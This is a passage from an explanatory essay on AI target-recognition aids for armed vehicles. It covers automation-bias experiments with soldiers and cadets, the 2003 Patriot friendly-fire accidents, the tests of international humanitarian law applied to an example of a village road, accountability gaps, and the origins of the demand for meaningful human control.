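The false-alarm-prone aid alerted students to every enemy, but they still missed between 22% and 45%. Chen and Terrence calculate that students who acted on every alert should have found more than 80%, so some must have been ignoring real alerts. Students with the miss-prone aid found at least half of the enemies although it pointed out only a fifth, so they were searching for themselves. This may also be why they noticed more civilians. With only 12 students per version, the differences between the two aids are suggestive at best.

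The aid's effect depended on the user. Students who rated themselves good at focusing and switching attention did better with the miss-prone aid, because they tended to disregard frequent doubtful alerts and look for themselves. The others did better with the false-alarm-prone aid, because they followed its alerts. Yet both groups reported about the same trust in the aid. Asking soldiers for their opinion of a system, as the Army did with ATLAS, is therefore a poor way to predict how they will use it.

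In a more worrying earlier experiment, the same researchers gave gunners an aid that made no mistakes. The gunners found more enemies but noticed significantly fewer of the civilians, whom the aid did not point out. For an armed vehicle near a village, overlooking those civilians could matter more than finding the extra enemies.

Some aids are so unreliable that they are worse than no aid. Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon that puts the threshold at about 70% reliability. That figure comes mainly from people monitoring displays, so it is not a safe standard for a gun. The students in Chen and Terrence's experiment weren't soldiers, and the aid showed them a direction rather than a label. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where gunners look than about whether they would believe a label such as "tank".

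### Whether people believe the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested more directly whether people believe an AI's advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short briefing on AI could make them trust its advice too readily. This effect is plausible, but the study did not test it, because it compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone.

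*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft from its wings and tail. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the members of the public.

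Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers' statistical model estimates that the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. In the practice rounds, where guessing would score about 50%, the public averaged 52% and the cadets 77%. Many of the civilians evidently could not do the task, so following advice was fairly sensible for them. A difference between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but this doesn't show that military training caused it.

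The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than over-reliance. This is doubtful because the paper seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer in those rounds hasn't rejected the advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, which would make roughly 519 easy rounds with advice, close to the paper's count of 516.

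*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of Israeli military personnel, provides stronger evidence of aversion. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 people took part in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), who conducted the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions against relying too much on one study.

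*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports the test closest to a remotely controlled turret. In it, 81 Australian officer cadets played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds showing an unknown person with, for example, a rifle or a camera. The cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

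These experiments are decent evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But the conditions favoured independent judgement. The Australian cadets could see the person and the object for themselves. In the aircraft tests, participants committed to an answer before they received any advice, whereas a gunner with a classifier usually sees the label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A gunner who has seen 200 correct labels in a row may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong one than a cadet in a 12-minute survey.

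### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by characteristics such as speed and flight path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both men aboard, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the radio query that friendly aircraft normally answer automatically, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not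 focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew had a minute, much longer than the few seconds an ATLAS operator might have, but it was not enough because they had little independent information to consult. They could not see the aircraft, and their battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked much of the wider picture of the airspace.

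The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic-missile attacks that Patriot engaged. Friendly flights outnumbered these attacks by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare classification error was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft eventually. The board wanted operators to be more involved.

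It would be unfair to blame these accidents only on gullible operators. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because organisational practice favoured the automatic settings. The Tornado crew died partly because another crew followed its Army training. Kahn and colleagues argue that, for military AI in general, if official procedures require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers and not with an individual's bias.

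### Choices made before anyone looks

Even an attentive approver can judge only what appears on the screen. By then, software may have chosen where to point the camera, which objects to mark with a box and which of those to show first. In the worked example, the crew see about 39 alerts and never consider the other 961 objects, so they can reject false alerts but can't correct omissions they don't know about.

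Davidovic takes this argument furthest. She argues that if an agent built on a language model has already decided what data to collect and what conflicting reports mean, a person deciding whether to fire has little left to judge. A classifier in a gunner's sight does much less. For example, it doesn't decide that a disagreement between two reports is tactically important. But even simple cues can affect what a person notices, as with the gunners who overlooked civilians when an aid pointed out only enemies.

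People have always depended on filtered information, and crews without AI classifiers also fire at the wrong targets. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that any information a person assesses can influence the decision, whether or not it comes from AI. A tank commander decides which sector his gunner searches, and a scout's report of "enemy armour ahead" can make a distant farm vehicle look like a threat.

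People can disregard a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own wrong judgement instead. On this account, more human influence over the shot would not have helped.

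The comparison with a scout rebuts the claim that any machine filtering destroys human control, but it does not show that a classifier and a scout are equivalent. A commander can ask a scout what he saw, and the scout may mention something nobody asked about, such as children near the vehicle, whereas a classifier has a fixed list of categories. A scout's mistake usually affects one unit, but every vehicle with the same software may make the same mistake on the same day.

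Machines can also produce far more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that could produce 50 a day. He worries that armies will strike many targets they would once have left alone, simply because they can now find them. His argument is theoretical and concerns intelligence targeting, but a faster gunner's sight could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes the risk that judgement becomes a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than the approver can question them.

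Some of the important judgements therefore belong to the people who set up the system. Kahn and colleagues dispute early reports that Israeli operators using Lavender, a system that generated targets in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, whoever chose those levels influenced more attacks than any single approver. An inquiry into a wrongful shot should start with that choice as well as with the person who pressed the button.

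### Remedies and their cost in speed

Training is attractive because it doesn't slow an engagement. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest it could reduce automation bias, though he acknowledged that cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military. The Patriot crew were trained too, so it matters what the training covers. Gunners need to practice with false alerts and missed targets from the software version they will use in the field, and to practice again after engineers retrain the model. Just reminding them of their duty may do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which telling people they were responsible for the final decision did not help.

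The evidence for displaying uncertainty is more mixed. In the hiring experiment, separate ratings for several qualities helped more than a single overall score. For a gunner, the equivalent might be "tracks visible, no gun barrel visible" instead of a score of 0.93. Checking those details through the sight should take him a few seconds at most. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to verify an output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

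More trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, however. In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap between strikes recommended by the system and those recommended by people. This is an improvement if participants had been rejecting good recommendations, but a danger if the system was wrong. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy. An army could get the same effect by advertising a classifier as thoroughly tested, without making it any more accurate.

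The benefits of an aid can still outweigh the bias it introduces. BrainFacts describes a study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, although automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The researchers then adjusted the model to reduce such mistakes. A clinician normally has more time than a gunner and isn't under fire, so an army would have to repeat the comparison in realistic conditions before claiming a similar gain.

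None of these experiments directly measures the effect of a slower approval. The Tornado case suggests that waiting helps when new information, such as a change in flight path, is likely to arrive. It helps much less with a parked truck that will look the same in ten seconds. The time lost is easier to estimate. In the earlier invented example, a crew needed 15 seconds per target by hand and five with ATLAS. Five more seconds of examination would bring the total to ten, still a third less than by hand. The delay could be fatal if the object is an enemy tank taking aim, so requiring it makes more sense when the object isn't threatening anyone or civilians may be nearby.

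Designers could also have the gunner identify the object before the label appears, as participants did in the aircraft tests. He could then compare his own judgment with the label. He would have to look at every object fully, so this would probably be practical only for objects the crew are seriously considering firing at.

A second approver can catch more errors if they have different information from the first. If two approvers each reject 70% of false alerts and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will reject 91% of those alerts. If both look at the same blurred picture with the same label, the figure may stay close to 70%. They can work at the same time, so the delay doesn't have to double, but a two-person crew may have nobody free to act as second approver. If either can veto a shot and each wrongly rejects one real target in 20, the pair will also reject almost one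 real target in ten, and some of those targets may fire on the vehicle.

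## The legal tests under international humanitarian law

A person who approves a shot needs a standard to judge it by, even with enough time and a clear view. International humanitarian law sets several, most of them in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states.

Suppose a tank crew is watching a village road 900 metres away. The turret camera picks out an object, and the screen shows "armoured vehicle, 0.91". Several people are standing near the object. Nobody has fired at the tank, and the gunner will fire only if the commander gives the order.

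### Distinction

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

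A classifier helps most in judging an object's nature. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists tanks and armoured personnel carriers among the objects that are generally military objectives by nature. A "truck" label would be much weaker evidence that an object is a military objective. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so, and fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.

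Even if "armoured vehicle" is correct, the object on the road could be any of these:

| What the object might be | Legal position | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy troop carrier in use | A military objective, subject to the remaining tests | Markings, movement, reports from other units |
| A friendly carrier | The rules on attacks concern violence against the adversary, but the crew obviously must not fire | A radio check, known positions of friendly units |
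| An armoured ambulance | Specially protected unless the enemy misuses it | A red cross or red crescent, stretchers |
| A bank's armoured van | A civilian object | Shape, company markings, local knowledge |
| A burnt-out wreck | Destroying it normally offers no military advantage | Scorching, missing parts, a cold engine |

More categories and a thermal camera would help with some of these. But a carrier waiting in ambush may have a cold engine too.

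The commander has to judge the people on the road separately. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. If he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part and soldiers may attack him. A theft for personal gain would look the same on camera, but he would remain protected.

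### Doubt, and why the law sets no error rate

Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is being used for military action must presume that it is not.

The presumption for objects doesn't quite fit the village road example, because the commander is unsure what the object is, not how someone is using it. The duty in Article 57 to verify targets covers this kind of doubt. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty concerns the specific object under attack. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but this doesn't establish that a detected object is a launcher and not a lorry.

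Sari supports this with judgments of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the Strugar case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. In the Dragomir Milošević case, the appeals judges did not accept that the character of the zones where attacks took place made those attacks lawful. A report that enemy armour is operating in the district would be useful evidence about the object on the village road, but it wouldn't establish what the object is.

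States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari collects these standards:

| Source of the standard | Certainty required |
|---|---|
| The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt requires the attacker to seek more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | A target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
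| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

Many lawyers reject the commentary's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. None of the standards sets an acceptable error rate. Sari argues against seeking a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk that a misidentification would create.

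A simple calculation illustrates this. Let *p* be the probability that the object is an enemy vehicle, *A* the cost of wrongly sparing an enemy vehicle, and *H* the cost of wrongly destroying a civilian one. Firing has the lower expected cost only if *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

*p* > *H* / (*A* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If destroying a civilian vehicle is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 90%. If the object is about to fire on the tank, *A* rises and the threshold falls. Courts don't use this formula, and there is no agreed scale for weighing civilian lives against danger to a tank crew. But it shows why a single fixed threshold would be too strict in some situations and too lax in others.

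A legal threshold of 90% wouldn't settle the village-road case either. Suppose that in a test set where half of all objects were armoured vehicles, 91% of the objects with this score were armoured vehicles. If only one object in 20 on village roads is an armoured vehicle, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 35%, because the odds are 19 times lower. That is too low even for Norway's standard, and it doesn't account for whether the vehicle belongs to the enemy.

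In the Karadžić case, the appeals judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. The classifier's label is one piece of that information, and the commander can use other evidence as well. How much weight the label deserves depends on what the commander knows about the classifier's errors in similar places.

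### People who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule also covers people whom the attacker should have recognised as *hors de combat* in the circumstances, so failing to look does not excuse a crew.

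Suppose two soldiers climb out of the vehicle on the road with their hands raised. The classifier may still give the armoured vehicle a score of 0.91, and the vehicle may still be a military objective, but the crew must not attack the two soldiers. Someone watching through the gun's sight has a good chance of noticing them.

Designers could train another model to detect raised hands or a white cloth. The ICRC doubts that such software could be reliable, because a soldier laying down a rifle and one preparing to shoulder it may look similar in sensor data. Governments also disagree about the best-known signal, the white flag, which Canada and the United States regard as a wish to negotiate and France and Belgium regard as surrender.

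The problem gets worse after a first hit, because a damaged carrier may still look like a carrier. A turret that needs only the label and the score could keep firing while wounded soldiers crawl out. A rule that stops the gun after one hit would reduce this danger, but it might let a working enemy vehicle shoot back.

The ICRC adds that if autonomous weapons can't recognise surrender or wounds, using them against people could breach Article 40, which prohibits fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The argument goes too far if it covers every weapon that can't recognise surrender, since an artillery shell can't either. It is more convincing for swarms that select one person after another, because many of those people might already be defenceless when the software selects them.

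### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target can be legal even if civilians are nearby, but Articles 51 and 57 prohibit it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects such as nearby houses.

The proportionality test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand. An unforeseeable death does not make an attack disproportionate if the commander reasonably expected no civilian casualties, but launching an attack that he expects to cause excessive civilian harm breaches the rule even if the shell fails to explode.

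Software can help estimate civilian harm by counting the people in view, measuring their distance from the vehicle and calculating who would be within range of the fragments. But it can't count people behind walls, and it may miss some in plain sight. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee. For example, if the shot would cut the power line to a clinic, harm to the patients inside counts even though they are out of the cameras' view.

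Military advantage is much harder for software to estimate because it depends on the rest of the battle. If the carrier is directing fire at a friendly column, the advantage of destroying the carrier may justify some risk to bystanders. If the same carrier is waiting for repairs, the advantage may be too small. A commander may know from orders and radio reports what the carrier is doing, but the turret's image may look the same in both cases.

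Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, assess the military advantage expected from an attack as a whole, not only from its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that form a concerted attack, but only if that attack has defined limits. The general benefit of wearing down the enemy's armour is therefore not enough to justify a dangerous shot in the village.

The Protocol sets no rate for exchanging civilian lives for vehicles, and two reasonable commanders may reach different answers. An engineer could program the turret with a rate, such as one expected civilian casualty per carrier. The software would apply this rate consistently, but the rate would have no basis in the Protocol and would not reflect the military importance of the particular carrier.

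### Precautions

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to act on these tests. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

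When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior officers could realistically carry out these duties. Sari reports that states now mostly take a wider view. Under the British military manual, a person is responsible if he has discretion over how to carry out the attack, which can include a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. The tank commander has this discretion. The gunner may have some too, depending on the order and on whether he can reject a label he thinks is wrong.

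"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. New Zealand's manual includes the reconnaissance available, the quality of existing information and the risk to soldiers who would gather more. On the village road, while nobody is shooting, the commander could:

- have the gunner study the vehicle at high magnification for markings, damage and the direction of its gun;
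- ask headquarters about friendly vehicles, peacekeepers and ambulances in the area;
- request a view from a drone or another tank;
- watch whether the people are unloading ammunition or just walking past;
- wait for the vehicle to leave the village; and
- choose the ammunition least likely to injure bystanders.

If the vehicle turns its gun towards the tank, most of these steps are no longer feasible. The commander may then fire on much less information, but he still needs a reasonable basis for believing that the target is lawful.

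Using a classifier can itself be a precaution. If the classifier finds a vehicle a minute before the crew would have, the crew has an extra minute to check the vehicle, though whether this protects anyone depends on how they use that time.

Using a fast weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that a slower one would have allowed. The ICRC argues that if an autonomous weapon leaves no time to intervene or warn civilians, the rules may require the attacker to use another available weapon that would. An officer therefore couldn't defend an automatic shot in the village just by arguing that the turret fired before anyone could stop it.

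### Weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The state must do this when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, means or method. The duty belongs to the state, even if the manufacturer holds most of the test data.

Reviewers consider how the army is normally expected to use the weapon. Among other things, they must check that it is not indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users can't direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A turret that works well against tanks in open desert would probably pass, even though firing it automatically in a village might be unlawful.

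The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to firing blindly. It considers weapons that change through machine learning during an attack likely to be indiscriminate by nature. A classifier that engineers retrain and test only between missions is easier to defend because it doesn't change during an attack. Engineers still can't trace each of its scores to a simple reason, and very few neural networks would pass if "explain" required that. A more practical reading would require reviewers to know what the software responds to, how often it errs and in which conditions. The reliability of the review would then depend on the quality of the tests.

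For the village-road turret, reviewers would need tests near civilian traffic as well as on a range. They could approve it for use by a gunner but forbid automatic fire in populated areas. According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again if a modification changes its function or effects. An update that changes which vehicles the classifier labels as armoured would meet that condition if the label controls the gun.

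A sight that only draws boxes is a harder case, since a ministry could argue that it is not a weapon. But Article 36 also covers "means or method of warfare", so reviewing the sight is the safer course if crews will routinely choose targets from the boxes. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders may never learn whether one took place.

### Whether beating human crews would be enough

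Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines need only make fewer mistakes than people. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* quotes a Pentagon official, Gordon Johnson, who predicted in 2005 that robots would do a better job than humans, partly because they feel no fear and don't forget their orders.

This argument has some support in law. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. If the turret attacks fewer civilian vehicles than human crews do in the same conditions, choosing it could itself be a precaution. Crews also make bad decisions and have fired at objects they never identified.

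The duty to take feasible precautions also requires the commander to compare the automatic turret with other ways of using it. In a hypothetical example, crews attack the wrong object in 6% of engagements and the automatic turret does so in 4%. If a person who checks the turret's choices stops half of its mistakes without stopping any correct shots, the rate falls to about 2%. The turret alone is more accurate than the crews, but its error rate is twice what it would be with the check. If there is time for the check, Article 57 gives the commander a strong reason to require it.

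A turret that makes fewer mistakes overall than a gunner could still attack more ambulances. It might also identify vehicles better than any gunner but fire at soldiers who are surrendering, an error that its error rate for vehicles doesn't measure. The argument for relying on the machine is strongest for incoming missiles, which leave almost no time for a check and carry no crew who could surrender, and much weaker for a vehicle parked on a village road.

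### Judging in advance or for each attack

Suppose nobody approves the individual shot. An hour ago, when the road was empty, the commander switched on a mode that fires at anything the system classifies as an "armoured vehicle" with a score above 0.90, in an area that includes the village. Lawyers disagree about whether he could complete his legal judgements when he switched it on.

The ICRC holds that only people can make these judgements. Nobody intervenes in an autonomous weapon's choice of targets once it is active, so the user has to assess the attack beforehand. On this view, an attack starts when someone activates the weapon. The user must ensure that every possible strike across the whole area and period of operation will be lawful, taking reasonably foreseeable changes into account. The ICRC cites as precedent the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment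 soldiers lay the mine.

Such an assessment is possible only if the user limits the weapon to certain targets, a small area, a short time and places without civilians. This is one reason the ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict others to targets that are military objectives by nature. Its position paper gives an example much like the village road case. Activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51 prohibits. The commander's last lawful chance to prevent the shot would therefore have been before he switched the mode on.

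Sari agrees that people must do much of the verification in advance but argues that they can't finish it then. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal category, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one those assessments concern. A commander can decide in advance that enemy troop carriers are military objectives, but can't confirm that a particular object is one before the weapon has found it. The duty to verify therefore continues after activation, and the weapon performs some of the verification.

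How much this matters depends on the weapon. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives at a transmitter that matches its stored list of hostile radars. The signal it detects also defines the category of targets. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets by learned visual features. Sari considers a version that searches for several types of vehicle, ranks them and divides its attacks among them. The features it has learned are only proxies for the facts that make a vehicle a lawful target, so more can go wrong than with the Harpy. The turret resembles this version because a vehicle's armour does not establish which side it belongs to or what it is doing.

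Sari also argues that the proportionality test can't apply until there is a specific target, because harm and advantage depend on what the target is and where it stands. He identifies three ways to handle this:

1. The weapon can send its information to a person who makes the assessment, but this slows the attack.
2. The software can make the assessment, but current AI is not good enough at such judgements.
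3. The weapon can abandon the attack whenever it detects possible civilian harm, but this makes it much less useful.

Abandoning the attack is the most plausible option for the turret, though it depends on the software detecting everyone nearby. In a village, it would also mean almost never firing, since nearly every shot could damage a house.

The ICRC's demand that every possible strike comply seems to exceed the Protocol's standard of doing everything feasible, unless its reference to foreseeable changes also leaves room for reasonable mistakes. Sari's reading fits the rulings about specific targets better, but it leaves a legal duty in force when there may be no person able to carry it out. He replies that those who launch the attack remain bound by the duty and must either give the weapon the capabilities it needs or bring a person back into the process.

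Both positions weigh against firing automatically on the village road. Their difference matters more in an empty desert. There, the ICRC would let a commander complete his assessment by choosing a place and time in which only military vehicles could appear. Sari would still require the weapon to identify each vehicle reliably before firing. Neither position settles how long an assessment made in advance remains valid. An hour that seems short in the desert may be far too long in a village on market day.

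### States outside the Protocol

As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel and Türkiye never signed. Most of the same duties still bind all three through customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding.

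The ICRC has published a numbered study of these rules. It is influential but not binding, and states sometimes dispute its conclusions. Its position paper matches the customary rules to the Protocol as follows:

| Test | Protocol article | Customary rule in the ICRC's study |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48 | 1 and 7 |
| Definition of a military objective | 52 | 8 |
| Doubt about persons and objects | 50 and 52 | 6 and 10 |
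| People who surrender or are wounded | 41 | 47 |
| Indiscriminate attacks | 51 | 11 to 13 |
| Proportionality | 51 and 57 | 14 |
| Precautions | 57 | 15 to 21 |
| Review of new weapons | 36 | None cited |

A crew from any of the three states would therefore face nearly the same tests on the village road. The main differences concern doubt and weapons review.

The United States long rejected a general presumption of civilian status. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts that the Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption for persons or objects. According to another post in the series, the manual also warned that a presumption could encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

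In July 2023 the Pentagon changed its position, and the manual now requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A lawyer who had advised American commanders complained in another Lieber Institute post that the new rule doesn't specify how much certainty is needed to overcome the presumption. The Pentagon maintains that commanders can still act quickly on good-faith assessments of the available information. An American crew can therefore treat the AI's label as information, but still needs to assess how good that information is.

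In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court also required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of a civilian whom the army accused of taking part in hostilities. The case concerned individuals, not vehicles, but it shows that a state that has not joined the Protocol can face similar requirements in its own courts.

The ICRC cites only the Protocol as the source of the duty to review weapons, so it is less certain that the duty binds states that never joined it. Customary law still prohibits those states from using weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A state can hardly be confident that it complies with this prohibition unless it examines its weapons, even if it has no formal duty to do so.

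### Responsibility and the accountability gap

Suppose the crew fire and the vehicle turns out to be a bank's van. The mistake alone would not necessarily breach the rules on attacks if they and their commanders had done everything feasible to verify the target and had reasonably believed it was military. If they skipped feasible checks, their state is responsible, even without proof that a particular soldier meant to break the law. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and can require it to pay compensation.

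Convicting a person of a war crime is harder. Under the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime only if the accused intentionally directed the attack at them. A disproportionate attack is a crime only if the accused knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A gunner who honestly believed a false label would normally lack the intent to attack civilians, even if he was careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, so the outcome can depend on which court hears the case.

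The people involved are in different positions:

- **The gunner** could be guilty if he fired after realising that the object was a civilian van or that the soldiers beside it were surrendering.
- **The tank commander** could be guilty on the same basis. In the automatic version, the main evidence would be what he knew about the software and the village when he switched the mode on.
- **Senior commanders** can be responsible for crimes that they ordered or culpably failed to prevent or punish. This is a poor fit for a software error, because a commander's failure to prevent a crime presupposes that a subordinate committed one.
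- **Developers** usually work far from the attack and often in peacetime. A prosecutor would need to connect their work to a particular crime and prove the required knowledge. An engineer who hid bad test results might be easier to pursue under national laws on fraud or negligence.

The accountability-gap argument starts from the fact that a machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that criminal law requires. If the turret selected the van and nobody intended to attack a civilian, there may be no one to convict. *Warfare* explains the worry that criminal law would then fail to encourage responsible use. The entry argues that the person who chose to activate the weapon is a better candidate for blame than a tool, but acknowledges that blaming this person may seem unfair if the machine did something unpredictable.

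The reply is persuasive when the danger was known. If test reports had warned that the classifier often mistakes vans for carriers, a commander who switched on automatic fire in a village could hardly treat the result as a surprise. The reply is weaker when each person made a small and apparently reasonable decision. For example, the engineer may have relied on the test team, the reviewer on the engineer, and the commander on the review.

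Criminal law leaves similar gaps when people fire without AI, since an honest mistake by a human gunner isn't normally a war crime either. With AI, more people influence the shot, and the same error may occur in every vehicle. State responsibility helps because it doesn't depend on finding one guilty person. Armies can also discipline soldiers for negligence that falls short of a war crime.

According to Sari, a June 2026 draft from the UN talks provides that states and individuals remain responsible throughout a weapon's life cycle and can't transfer responsibility to machines. That would not supply the intent needed for a conviction. To tell a reckless activation from an honest mistake, investigators would need to know the software version, the threshold, the warnings in the test reports and what was on the screen before the shot. An army that doesn't keep those records widens the accountability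 gap already left by the law.

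## What meaningful human control means and who demands it

Additional Protocol I does not explicitly require a person to control each attack. Many campaigners, ethicists and governments want a rule that does, and they usually call what they want meaningful human control. They agree much less about what a person would have to see, do or understand to have it.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's rule on weapons reviews. The group was responding to an ambiguity in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that, according to Ministry of Defence doctrine, going from a drone that reports targets to one that attacks them using its own sensors would be only a small technical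 step. The ministry considered such attacks legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. The minister's promise did not clearly exclude such a drone, since people would still set its mission.

The group therefore asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks*, with at least these requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting this object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
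- **Action.** A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The ministry had described proportionality as difficult for a machine to "solve". Article 36 objected to that word because nobody can calculate the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. Someone has to make a moral judgement and defend it to others, and the law develops through those arguments. On this view, letting a machine make the judgement would change the law even if the machine never judged badly.

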